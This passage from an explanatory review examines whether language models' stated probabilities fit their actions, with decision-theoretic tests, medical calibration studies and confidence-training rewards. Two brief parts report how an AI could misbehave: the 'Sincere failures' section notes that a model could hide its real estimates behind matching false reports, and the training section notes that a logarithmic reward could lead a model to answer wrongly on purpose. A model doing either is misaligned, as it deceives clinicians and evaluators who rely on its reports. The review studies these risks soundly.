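The first consequence, called sufficiency, is that once the agent's belief is known, its action provides no further information about whether the patient is ill.

The agent sees the evidence $x$ and forms a belief $B$ from it. Its choice probabilities then depend only on $B$, so write them as $q_a(B)$. The agent can't see whether the patient is ill, and the randomness in its choices has nothing to do with illness, so

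$$\Pr(a\mid x,\theta)=q_a(B).$$

Now take all the patients for whom the agent has the same belief. They may differ in their evidence, but each has the same choice probabilities. Averaging over them gives

$$\Pr(a\mid B,\theta)=q_a(B)=\Pr(a\mid B).$$

The agent is therefore as likely to test an ill patient as a healthy one with the same $B$. If it reports its belief truthfully, this must also hold for patients with the same reported probability.

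Yamin and colleagues prove that sufficiency holds even when the agent distorts probabilities, as people often do by overweighting small risks. It holds because the distorted probability still depends only on the belief.

Consider 100 patients for whom a system reports a 30% chance of disease. It recommends testing for half of them:

| Recommendation | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 25 | 25 | 50 |
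| Don't test | 5 | 45 | 50 |

The report is calibrated, since 30 of the 100 patients are ill. But the system tests 83% of the ill patients and 36% of the healthy ones, and sufficiency requires these rates to be equal. Its recommendations split the patients into one group with a 50% risk and another with a 10% risk. A clinic with a 20% threshold that relied on the reported number would test everyone, including the 50 patients whose risk is 10%.

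Conditional mutual information measures the size of this violation as the average amount by which learning the action reduces uncertainty about illness among patients with the same reported probability. For a risk $r$, the uncertainty in nats is $-r\ln r-(1-r)\ln(1-r)$. At 30%, it is 0.61. It is 0.69 for the tested group and 0.33 for the untested group, which averages to 0.51. Learning the action therefore reduces uncertainty by about 0.10 nats. Recalibration can't lower this figure, because the reported probability is already right on average.

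If the true value is above zero, no near-rational agent could hold the reported probabilities as its beliefs and act this way, whatever its preferences over outcomes. The converse does not hold. An agent that reports random numbers and acts by tossing a coin satisfies sufficiency, because its actions carry no information about illness.

### Monotonicity

The second consequence concerns how actions change as the reported probability rises. With two states, a patient is ill with probability $p$, and the expected utility of an action is

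$$v_a(p)=u(a,0)+p\,d_a,\qquad d_a=u(a,1)-u(a,0).$$

Here $d_a$ is the utility of action $a$ for an ill patient minus its utility for a healthy one. If the utility is −9 for not testing an ill patient, −1 for testing a healthy one, and 0 for the other two outcomes, then $d_a$ is 0 − (−1) = 1 for testing and −9 − 0 = −9 for not testing. For a deferral with the same utility for both patients, $d_a$ is 0.

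Let $q$ be the agent's choice probabilities at belief $p$, and $q'$ its choice probabilities at a higher belief $p'$. At $p$ the agent does at least as well with $q$ as it would with $q'$, and at $p'$ it does at least as well with $q'$:

$$q\cdot v(p)-C(q)\ \ge\ q'\cdot v(p)-C(q'),$$
$$q'\cdot v(p')-C(q')\ \ge\ q\cdot v(p')-C(q).$$

Adding the two inequalities makes the penalties cancel. Moving from the lower belief to the higher one changes the expected utility of action $a$ by $(p'-p)\,d_a$, so what remains is $(p'-p)\sum_a (q'_a-q_a)\,d_a\ge 0$. Dividing by the positive number $p'-p$ gives

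$$\sum_a q'_a d_a\ \ge\ \sum_a q_a d_a .$$

The sum measures how well the agent's actions suit an ill patient, and it can't fall as the belief rises. If the penalty is strictly convex, the sum rises whenever an increase in the belief changes the choice probabilities.

When the only choices are testing and not testing, the share of patients tested must move in one direction. With more actions, the share of any one of them can go up and down. It makes sense to defer rarely at 5%, often at 20% and rarely again at 60%. (An earlier form of the theory compared actions two at a time, which required the further assumption that the relative odds of two actions don't depend on what else is available. The index avoids it.)

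### Measuring the margin

A researcher sees how often a system chooses each action but doesn't know the values of $d_a$. Yamin and colleagues search for the values that make the system look as consistent as possible. They sort the cases into five groups by reported probability and calculate the share of each action in each group. They also rescale the values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.

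A linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints, then finds the values that maximise the smallest rise in the index between neighbouring groups, skipping neighbours with identical shares. The program runs once for every choice of which action gets 0 and which gets 1, and the largest result is the margin. A positive margin means that some set of values makes the index rise at every step where behaviour changes. A zero margin means that some set of values keeps the index from falling, but none makes it rise at every such step. A negative margin means that the index falls somewhere for every set of values.

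Here is a small example with three groups and three actions:

| Mean reported probability | "Not ill" | Defer | "Ill" | Index at the best values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.1 |
| 20% | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.4 |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.7 |

If "not ill" has the value 0, "ill" the value 1 and deferral an unknown value $w$, the index is $0.2w$ in the first group, $0.1+0.6w$ in the second and $0.6+0.2w$ in the third. It rises by $0.1+0.4w$ from the first group to the second and by $0.5-0.4w$ from the second to the third. Increasing $w$ increases the first rise and reduces the second, so the smaller rise is largest at $w=0.5$, where both are 0.3. No other assignment of 0 and 1 does better, so the margin is 0.3.

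Deferral rises from 20% to 60% and falls back to 20% without causing a violation. With only two actions, if the share of patients tested followed the same path, no choice of values could prevent a fall, and the margin would be −0.4.

The maximum margin depends on the number of groups, because all the index's rises must fit between 0 and 1. With three groups, the margin can't exceed 0.5 if the shares change at both steps. With five groups and four changes, it can't exceed 0.25, so a margin of 0.1 would be fairly large.

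### When both conditions hold

Yamin and colleagues also prove the converse. If a system satisfies both sufficiency and monotonicity, then some near-rational agent whose beliefs are the reported probabilities would produce exactly the same pattern of reports, actions and outcomes. The two conditions are therefore necessary and sufficient for such an agent to exist. A researcher who has only the reports, actions and outcomes, and makes no assumptions about costs, has nothing further to test.

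For more than two states, the theorem replaces the rising index with a condition called cyclic monotonicity. Take any sequence of beliefs $b_1,\dots,b_M$ that returns to its start, so that $b_{M+1}=b_1$. The condition is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} q(b_m)\cdot\big(v(b_m)-v(b_{m+1})\big)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

In other words, the agent couldn't gain in total by moving each pattern of choices to the next belief in the sequence. With two states, this condition is equivalent to the index never falling.

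The proof constructs the agent using a theorem by the mathematician R. Tyrrell Rockafellar, which guarantees that choices satisfying the condition are the slopes of some convex function. That function can be used to derive a penalty $C$ under which the choices are optimal. The constructed agent believes the reported probability and draws its action at random with the observed frequencies. Because sufficiency holds for the real system, its actions do not depend on whether the patient is ill once the report is fixed. The same is true of the constructed agent, so the two match.

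The penalty from this construction is convex but might not be strictly convex. If it isn't, the agent may be indifferent between several patterns of choice, and the theorem only requires the observed pattern to be one of the best. An index that stays level while behaviour changes is therefore compatible with the theorem, even though it would violate the stricter definition of the agent.

The theorem also covers agents whose beliefs make no difference to what they do. System C, for example, reports the correct risks but recommends testing every fourth patient in each group. Its actions are unrelated to illness within each group, and its testing rate never changes, so it satisfies both conditions. Under the theory, it counts as an agent whose penalty is large enough to override its beliefs. A pass is more informative if the actions respond clearly to the reported probability.

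A system that tested the patients at 2% but not those at 20% would also pass, because the fitted costs could make testing better suited to healthy people. Researchers can rule this out by requiring testing to have the higher $d_a$. Even then, passing depends only on the order of the reported probabilities. System B, whose reports are all too low, passes if it tests everyone in its higher-probability group and nobody in its lower one, so researchers still need to measure calibration separately.

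### Two further checks

A rational agent's belief that a patient has pneumonia shouldn't depend on what is at stake. Decision theorists call this prize independence. Yamin and colleagues test it by asking for the same probability under two framings, an ordinary question and one that announces that squared error will be used to score the answer. For $n$ patients and $r$ repetitions, with $p_{ij}$ the ordinary report and $p'_{ij}$ the report under the scoring prompt, the difference is

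$$\Delta=\sqrt{\frac{1}{nr}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{r}(p'_{ij}-p_{ij})^2}.$$

A model's answers to two framings of a question will differ even if the framing has no effect, because its answers vary when it gets the same question twice. If repeated answers have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, two independent answers will typically differ by about 11 points ($\sqrt2\times 8$). Only a larger difference suggests that the framing matters.

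The researchers also wrote a prompt with absolute error as the stated scoring rule. Absolute error isn't a proper scoring rule, so a model could give a different answer under this prompt without having a different belief.

The second check uses the law of total probability. Suppose a model puts a patient's chance of structural heart disease at 30% without knowing the result of an electrocardiogram. Asked about the missing result, it gives a 25% chance that the tracing shows a thickened heart wall. It puts the chance of disease at 60% if it does and 15% if it doesn't. These answers imply

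$$0.25\times 0.60+0.75\times 0.15=0.2625,$$

or about 26%, roughly 4 points lower than the original report. Yamin and colleagues divide the gap by the original report, which here gives 12.5%. They compare the results with those of a statistical model that learned from the true probabilities, since even a good predictor won't be perfectly consistent.

This check doesn't involve actions, and a near-rational agent can fail it. Someone might act sensibly on each of the four numbers above even though the numbers are inconsistent with one another. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues) likewise measures inconsistencies among a model's probabilities. Calibration doesn't rule out such inconsistencies either. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou) found that widely used confidence estimates systematically violated conditions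 for coherent belief while appearing well calibrated.

### Sincere failures and insincere passes

A system that reports sincerely can still fail the sufficiency test just because it rounds. Suppose a system correctly believes that 50 patients have a 26% risk and 50 have a 34% risk, reports 30% for all of them, and tests those whose risk it believes is above 30%. Its actions then separate the two groups, but the effect is small, at about 0.004 nats.

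Noise can do more damage. The table of 100 patients could come from a system that believes some patients have a 50% risk and others a 10% risk, and acts on those beliefs, but often reports a risk 20 points above or below what it believes. The patients with a reported risk of 30% are then a mixture of the two groups. The system's reports measure its beliefs poorly, even though it isn't hiding anything.

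Ordinary noise can explain a small violation, but it's a less convincing explanation for a large one. Suppose the system's beliefs are accurate, and that among patients reported at 30% they are normally distributed around 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the system tests every patient whose risk it believes is above 30%, the tested patients have an average risk of 38% and the others 22%, which gives a violation of about 0.015 nats. A violation of 0.10 nats would require a standard deviation of around 25 points.

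Some of this noise may be real change in what the model concludes. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about the same case five separate times, then sampled five probabilities after each round of reasoning. About half of the variation within a case came from differences between the rounds. A model that answers two questions about a patient in separate conversations may therefore report one belief and act on another.

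This problem comes from asking the two questions in separate conversations. Asking both in one conversation would mostly remove it, but the model could then choose an action that fits the number it has just written. A better option is to average many reports for each patient. Averaging more reports reduces random variation but not the effect of information that the model consistently leaves out. Smolin and Wilder take a related approach and infer a single latent belief from a model's answers to many prompts.

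Failure can also occur when an action is more harmful for some patients than for others, which is common in medicine. Suppose a system believes that 50 middle-aged patients and 50 frail elderly ones all have a 30% risk, when the true figures are 50% and 10%. It tests only the middle-aged patients because the test is dangerous for frail people. This again produces the table above. The system reported what it believed and had a good reason for treating the groups differently, but that reason isn't valid under the theory because frailty is part of the evidence.

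Researchers can deal with this by testing sufficiency separately for frail patients and other patients. But they shouldn't hold all of the evidence fixed. A system has no information about the illness beyond that evidence, so every system would pass the test.

A system can pass these tests while misreporting its probabilities. One that deliberately halved every probability would pass, since halving keeps the order the same. A system could also hide its real estimates by choosing actions that match its false reports. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't exclude deception by a sufficiently sophisticated agent, and they describe a pass as closer to failing to disprove the report than to proving that the model holds the belief. A pass also applies only to the kinds of cases that the researchers tried.

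### Whether "belief" is the right word

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs, and about where one should look for them. Herrmann and Levinstein are sceptical that anyone can find stable beliefs in a model from its behaviour alone. They prefer to look at its internal activations, the numbers that it computes while processing text, and they set four requirements for an internal state to count as belief-like:

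- **Accuracy:** it should mostly be right about settled facts that the model can be expected to know.
- **Coherence:** it should stay consistent when a sentence is reworded, negated or combined with another.
- **Uniformity:** it should take the same form across subjects, from geography to arithmetic.
- **Use:** the model should rely on it when producing its output.

Accuracy alone can mislead. In earlier work, the same two philosophers examined probes, small programs designed to detect from a model's activations whether a sentence is true. On a set of common facts, the probes were right more than 80% of the time. When the researchers added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%. The probes had apparently been detecting something that coincided with truth in the original sentences.

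Yamin and colleagues present their tests as a way to apply the "use" requirement, but the tests match it imperfectly. A researcher can test use directly by altering the internal state that seems to represent "true" and checking whether the model's answers get worse. Sufficiency and monotonicity only concern relationships between outputs. When the probability and the action come from separate conversations, the written number can't have caused the action, so at best both reflect the same underlying state.

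However, one argument against behavioural evidence has weakened. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein could object that language models did little besides produce text. Models now also act as agents, so there is far more behaviour to examine.

This rests on an older disagreement about what belief is. On the representational view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, believing something involves having a mental representation with that content. Interpretationists think that whether a system has beliefs depends on whether we can predict its actions well enough by attributing beliefs and desires to it and assuming it is rational. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that, on this second view, beliefs are patterns in a system's overall behaviour and don't need any particular internal counterpart.

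A model's internal representations and its dispositions to act can both be evidence of what it believes. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* considers both. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that even researchers who look for beliefs inside a model need behaviour to justify attributing them.

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argues, in a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that a bare language model's behaviour is too limited for it to make conceptual sense to say it has beliefs. He considers the question more open for systems that converse with users, because they have some contact with external reality. A related argument holds that a model can't know anything because all it does is predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model succeeds at it.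 Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and we still keep track of the truth about many things because that helps us reproduce.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models plausibly lack them. If they are right, a model that writes "30%" isn't reporting anything.

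The behavioural reply is that the tests can check whether the reported number accounts for what the system does, even if the number doesn't mean anything in this sense. Wilder considers it productive to attribute beliefs to a system if knowing them helps predict its behaviour in new situations. The prediction must also work by treating the system as at least somewhat rational, he adds, since many systems are perfectly predictable without having beliefs. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything.

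Replacing the word "belief" doesn't settle much. In Jessica Hullman's satirical dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a speaker replaces "beliefs" with "subjective distributions", then "risk representations", then "pseudo-probability vectors", and each term draws a new objection. Hullman notes in the discussion that "belief distribution" is the conventional term for the probabilities an agent gives in a decision problem. One of her readers has a more practical worry, that the word "belief" encourages people to think of a language model as a person. This seems a good reason to avoid the word when presenting a diagnosis to a patient, but the choice of word doesn't affect the mathematics.

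Wilder also asks whether the belief would belong to the underlying model, the model with a particular set of instructions, or the model partway through one conversation. The distinction affects how to interpret the tests. If the probability and the recommendation come from separate conversations, the tests show whether the underlying model is consistent across conversations. A clinician who reads both in the same conversation depends on the conclusion reached there, which could be different.

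## Studies that compare stated confidence with correct answers

Much of the research on whether language models' stated confidence reflects their reliability uses questions with known answers, such as medical exam questions or published cases. The model gives an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100%, and researchers mark the answer right or wrong. The calibration measures and the AUROC are calculated as before, with "the answer is correct" in place of "the patient is ill".

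### Ways of obtaining a confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, either along with the answer or in a second prompt that shows the model its answer. This measures what the model writes about its answer, so the wording of the request may matter. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, by Boie and colleagues, used a second prompt that told models to rate the "uncertainty" of an answer on a scale where 100 meant completely certain, which even a person could misread.

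Researchers with access to a model's token probabilities can instead measure how strongly it favours each answer option. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, did this with two small open models. Their option probabilities were far too high, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.242 and 0.486. Temperature scaling, which divides the scores behind the probabilities by a single number, made the probabilities less extreme without changing their order. This removed 82–93% of the ECE but did not change the models' accuracy. On the English questions, the better model still had to list 63% of the options to include the right answer 90% of the time.

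Confidence can also be estimated from agreement among repeated answers. If a model answers the same question 20 times and chooses option A 12 times, its majority share is 60%. An entropy-based score also depends on how the other eight answers are spread. With five options, the score is 0.58 if all eight are B and 0.41 if they split evenly between B and C. Agreement measures repeatability, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a perfect score.

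In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on 94 multiple-choice quiz cases, with 20 answers per case from each model. They also tried a hybrid, which multiplies an option's share of the answers by the average confidence the model states for it. For example, an option chosen 12 times out of 20 with an average confidence of 80% gets 48%.

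| | Correct (majority vote) | AUROC: stated / agreement / hybrid | ECE: stated / agreement / hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 0.53 / 0.78 / 0.83 | 0.21 / 0.12 / 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.72 / 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.18 / 0.14 / 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | 0.71 / 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.34 / 0.27 / 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 0.60 / 0.58 / 0.63 | 0.47 / 0.38 / 0.36 |

Here, "stated" is the number in the model's first response, and "agreement" is the entropy-based score. Median human accuracy on these cases was 59%, with most answers coming from radiologists and trainees.

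The hybrid looks best overall, but its ECE is lower partly because it multiplies two numbers below 1, which gives a result smaller than either. This helps when a model is overconfident and would hurt if it were underconfident. Han and colleagues also devised the hybrid using the same 94 cases. The 95% interval for GPT-5's hybrid ECE runs from 0.07 to 0.21, so the improvement for any one model could be much smaller than it appears in the table.

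*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, a 2026 study of image questions, also supports using agreement in some form. It found that repeated sampling gave better calibration than stated confidence in models of 7–8 billion parameters. No style of prompting helped consistently, and asking the model to reason step by step made little or no difference. However, repeated sampling is slow. GPT-5 took about 70 seconds to answer an ultrasound case once and 29 minutes to answer it 20 times, although Han and colleagues found that about ten repetitions were enough.

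### Exam questions

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 655 licensing-exam questions and two rewordings of each, 1,965 questions in all. Average confidence was 76.1% for correct answers and 74.4% for wrong ones, so confidence barely distinguished the two. GPT-4o had one of the largest gaps, at 5.4 percentage points, and Qwen2-7B was slightly more confident when it was wrong. The same year, Griot and colleagues used the MetaMedQA question set to argue that language models lack the metacognition, or awareness of their own knowledge, that reliable medical reasoning needs.

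Newer models do better. Boie and colleagues asked six models 100 questions from each of 20 specialties:

| | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if it always wrote 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |

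The last column shows the ECE each model would have if it always reported a confidence of 100, which equals its share of wrong answers. Gemini 2.5's confidence was barely better calibrated than this constant. Claude's was clearly better, with about half the error. An ECE below 0.1 is easy to reach on questions that a model gets right nine times out of ten.

The difference between Claude and GPT-5 is too small to show that one is better calibrated. Boie and colleagues averaged ECEs calculated separately for each specialty, and 100 questions per specialty is a small sample. A perfectly calibrated model that was 90% confident in every answer would still show an average ECE of about 0.024 by chance, and more if it used several confidence levels. Specialties differed more, with an average ECE across models of 0.041 for skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident.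 The researchers didn't control for difficulty, so the questions in social and preventive medicine may have been harder or more ambiguous.

They also write that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one in ten decisions is confidently wrong, but a model that answered every question correctly with 90% confidence would have an ECE of 0.10 and no wrong answers.

*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) used MetaMedQA again, testing two OpenAI models on 1,373 questions. The small GPT-4.1-nano was right 56.4% of the time with an average confidence of 79.7%. GPT-5.5 was right 84.9% of the time with an average confidence of 91.2%. Its ECE was 0.062, compared with 0.276 for the smaller model, and its AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.58. GPT-5.5's results are hard to reconcile with a general lack of metacognition in LLMs. But it recognised only 67.8% of the questions whose correct answer was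 missing from the options and 56.2% of the unanswerable questions, and its average confidence was still high when it was wrong.

### Images, and the option to decline

Models' confidence seems less informative when they interpret images. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) tested three models on 318 cases. Their average confidence in their first diagnosis was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5, and it hardly differed between cases that dermatologists found easy and difficult. In *Confident but Unreliable* (2026), a test on brain scans, the most accurate model was also the most confident when it was wrong. MedGemma-4B, a version of Gemma-3-4B trained for medicine, detected tumours better than the general model but was no less confident in its errors.

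RadLE 2.0, a radiology benchmark from Ashoka University in India, compared 16 models with a panel of radiologists on 200 cases and let the models answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a correct answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses as many, and declining scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000. Claude Fable 5 scored highest among the models, with 758, although Gemini 3 Pro gave more correct diagnoses. Several models would have scored much higher if they had declined more often.

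The RadLE score measures something slightly different from calibration. Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of being right, and its stated confidence sets the number of points $s$ at stake. If it gains $s$ points when right and loses $s$ when wrong at every confidence level, its expected score is $ps-(1-p)s=(2p-1)s$. The best strategy is then to claim full confidence whenever $p$ is above 50% and decline to answer otherwise. A model that accurately reported 70% confidence would score worse, on average, than one that reported 100%. RadLE therefore measures whether a model can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong more than whether its stated probabilities are accurate. This is still useful, because a cautious system should hand a case to a radiologist when it is unsure.

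### How the Brier score and ECE can disagree

In the study of blistering diseases of the mouth, Claude Opus 4.7 had the better Brier score and Gemini Pro 3 the better ECE. This Brier score covers the probabilities of all four diseases, while the ECE covers only the top diagnosis. That isn't the main reason the models rank differently on the two measures, because Claude's Brier score was still slightly better (0.104 against 0.109) when Abou-Bakr and colleagues calculated it for the top diagnosis alone, though the difference could be chance.

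In a simplified example, model X gets 92 of 100 cases right. It states 70% confidence when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. Model Y gets 86 right and always states 85% confidence.

- X's ECE is 0.92 × 0.30 + 0.08 × 0.40 = 0.31, and its Brier score is 0.92 × 0.30² + 0.08 × 0.40² = 0.096.
- Y's ECE is 0.86 − 0.85 = 0.01, and its Brier score is 0.86 × 0.15² + 0.14 × 0.85² = 0.12.

Y is well calibrated and X is poorly calibrated. However, X is correct more often and is never very confident in a wrong answer, while Y's confidence does not help identify which of its answers are wrong. X's advantages improve its Brier score but not its ECE.

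The real models differed in a similar way. Each model rated its confidence as low, moderate or high, in addition to giving probabilities. Claude rated 18 of the 200 cases as low-confidence, and these included 14 of its 16 errors. Gemini never chose "low", but it rated 72 cases as moderate, and these included 20 of its 28 errors. A specialist who reviewed only the least confident group would have caught 88% of Claude's errors by checking 18 cases, or 71% of Gemini's by checking 72. Claude was therefore much more useful for deciding which cases to review, even though it had the worse ECE and Gemini was better for reading a percentage at face value.

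Claude's underconfidence still worsened its Brier score, which was 0.104 for its top diagnoses. The score would have been 0.074 if Claude had given each of those diagnoses a probability of 92%, its actual accuracy. Recalibration should therefore improve the score considerably without changing the diagnoses.

### Training for calibrated confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Under this rule a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge, and nothing discourages overconfidence. Damani and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), have the model state a confidence $q$ and subtract a Brier penalty. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

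$$R=c-(q-c)^2.$$

For an answer with a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p-\big[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\big]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The expected reward is highest when $q=p$, where $q$ is the model's stated chance of being right and $p$ is its actual chance, so the model does best by stating its actual chance. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by averaging over users with different tolerances for error.

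The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, which matters because a logarithmic penalty could lead a model to give wrong answers on purpose, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and says so has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It would do better to give an answer it knows is wrong, state 0% confidence and receive 0. The same is true whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic score but avoids this problem by rewarding the model only for the confidence it attaches to an answer it has already given.

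*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) criticises two recent proposals for using rewards that are not proper scores, including one that penalises the absolute gap between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. *CARE* (2026) applies confidence training to questions about medical images, rewarding high confidence in correct answers and penalising it in wrong ones. A reward can fit that description without guaranteeing calibration, as RadLE's scoring does.

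The medical evidence for this kind of training is still thin. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) trained models with 4 and 7 billion parameters to state better confidence on multiple-choice image questions. Their confidence still couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones on questions that needed several steps of clinical reasoning, which is where a clinician would most want it to be reliable. Because these models are small, the result doesn't show that the approach can't work for frontier systems.

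### Disease probabilities from models and clinicians

A few studies have asked for probabilities of disease and compared the answers with those of clinicians. Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, gave GPT-4 the five cases from Morgan and colleagues' survey of practitioners. They ran the same prompt 100 times. The table shows median estimates for three of the cases, in per cent:

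| | | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Evidence | 25–42 | 46–65 | 10–19 |
| | GPT-4 | 72 | 95 | 25 |
| | Clinicians | 80 | 95 | 50 |
| Breast cancer | Evidence | 0.2–0.3 | 3–9 | under 0.05 |
| | GPT-4 | 1 | 8 | 0.2 |
| | Clinicians | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Cardiac ischaemia | Evidence | 1–4 | 2–11 | 0.4–3 |
| | GPT-4 | 3 | 69 | 5 |
| | Clinicians | 10 | 70 | 5 |

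GPT-4's average error after a negative test result was lower than the clinicians' in all five cases. After a positive result, it was more accurate than the clinicians in two cases, about as accurate in two and less accurate in one. The case where it was less accurate described bacteria in the urine without symptoms but called it a urinary tract infection. Some clinicians noticed the mistake, but GPT-4's estimates seem to have been based on the label.

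Part of GPT-4's advantage came from giving similar answers each time, whereas the clinicians' answers varied widely. In the urinary case, GPT-4's median estimate before testing was further from the truth than the clinicians' (26% against 20%, when the real figure was at most 1%), yet its average error was smaller. Comparing average errors is fair for a patient who will see only one clinician, but it is less informative about who reasons better.

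The changes between estimates are more worrying. In the cardiac case, the evidence supports a two- to threefold increase in the odds of disease after a positive result. GPT-4's medians imply an increase of about 70-fold, and the clinicians' about 20-fold. After a negative result, GPT-4's median rose from 3% to 5%, when it should have fallen if the test detects the disease at all. Its individual estimates could be close to the right values even when the change between them was wrong. GPT-4 correctly answered the fifth case, a purely statistical exercise in which the chance of disease after a positive result was 2%. The median clinician's answer was 95%.

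GPT-4 is several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of what current models would do. A newer evaluation, *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), has models estimate the probability that a patient will need ventilation, given data that change over time.

Dani, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, also compared models and clinicians on the same scale, though with older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3. The models read descriptions of epileptic seizures and gave a likelihood for each of seven brain regions where the seizure might have started. Two neurologists used sliders to do the same for 81 of the descriptions. The correct answers came from patients whose seizures stopped after surgeons removed part of the brain, which is better evidence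 of where the seizures started than an examiner's opinion. The best models came close to the clinicians' accuracy when prompts guided their reasoning. But experts who read the explanations found that some correct predictions relied on invented facts and inaccurate citations.

### From answer keys to patients

The mix of cases in a question bank is artificial. Each of the four blistering diseases made up a quarter of the cases in Abou-Bakr and colleagues' study, although linear IgA disease, on which both models did worst, is probably much rarer in practice. In one illustrative clinical mix, the researchers gave it 5% of cases and mucous membrane pemphigoid, the disease it was most often confused with, 25%. Suppose a model calibrated on the balanced set gives each of these two diseases a probability of 50%. In the clinical mix, linear IgA disease is a fifth as common as in the study, while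 pemphigoid's share is unchanged, so the probability of linear IgA disease should fall to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. The change in mix alone raises Claude's overall accuracy from 92.0% to 96.8%.

Confidence in an answer also leaves out much of what a clinician needs. A model might be 90% confident that muscle strain is the most likely cause of a patient's chest pain, and be well calibrated on such questions. The clinician still wouldn't know whether the chance of a blood clot in the lung is 0.5% or 8%, and the decision to order a scan depends on that probability. Asking the model for a probability for every option helps only if the dangerous diagnosis is on the list.

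Most of these studies also don't observe a decision. RadLE comes closest by allowing models to decline, but its scoring rule sets the penalty for a wrong answer. Abou-Bakr and colleagues asked for a management plan as well as a diagnosis, and specialists judged Claude's initial plan appropriate in all 200 cases, including the 16 it had misdiagnosed. The researchers didn't test whether the plans changed with the probabilities.

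## Experiments that pair a reported probability with a decision

To check whether a model's actions fit its probabilities, researchers need the action and the reported probability for the same case. They also need the outcome, because a test of sufficiency checks whether the action carries information about illness that the reported probability leaves out. Two earlier lines of work compared what models write with something else they do, but each had only some of these three.

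### Dice and bets

*Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of obtaining probabilities from 12 open models. One was to ask multiple-choice questions, such as how likely a fair die is to land on 2. The other was to give the models a text about a die roll that stopped just before the result, and read off the probabilities they assigned to the possible next words.

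For a single die, or a choice between equally likely options, the larger models almost always answered correctly, but their next-word probabilities were far from even and usually favoured face 1 or option A. When the text mentioned that the result was an even number, the answers got much worse, while the next-word probabilities of odd numbers correctly fell to nearly zero.

The next-word probabilities may not be beliefs about dice. They predict how a text continues, and a writer who makes up a die roll may not pick every face equally often. These experiments also included no decision, so they couldn't test whether either number helps explain one.

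In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for their confidence in events on the forecasting site Metaculus. They then showed each model the market's probability and asked it to bet to maximise either its expected money or the expected logarithm of its money.

Suppose the market puts the probability of an event at 40% and the model puts it at 60%. A contract that pays a dollar if the event happens costs 40 cents, but by the model's estimate it is worth 60 cents. The model should therefore bet that the event will happen, whether its goal is to maximise expected money or the expected logarithm of its capital. For the first goal, it should bet all its capital, and for the second, it should bet (0.60 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or a third.

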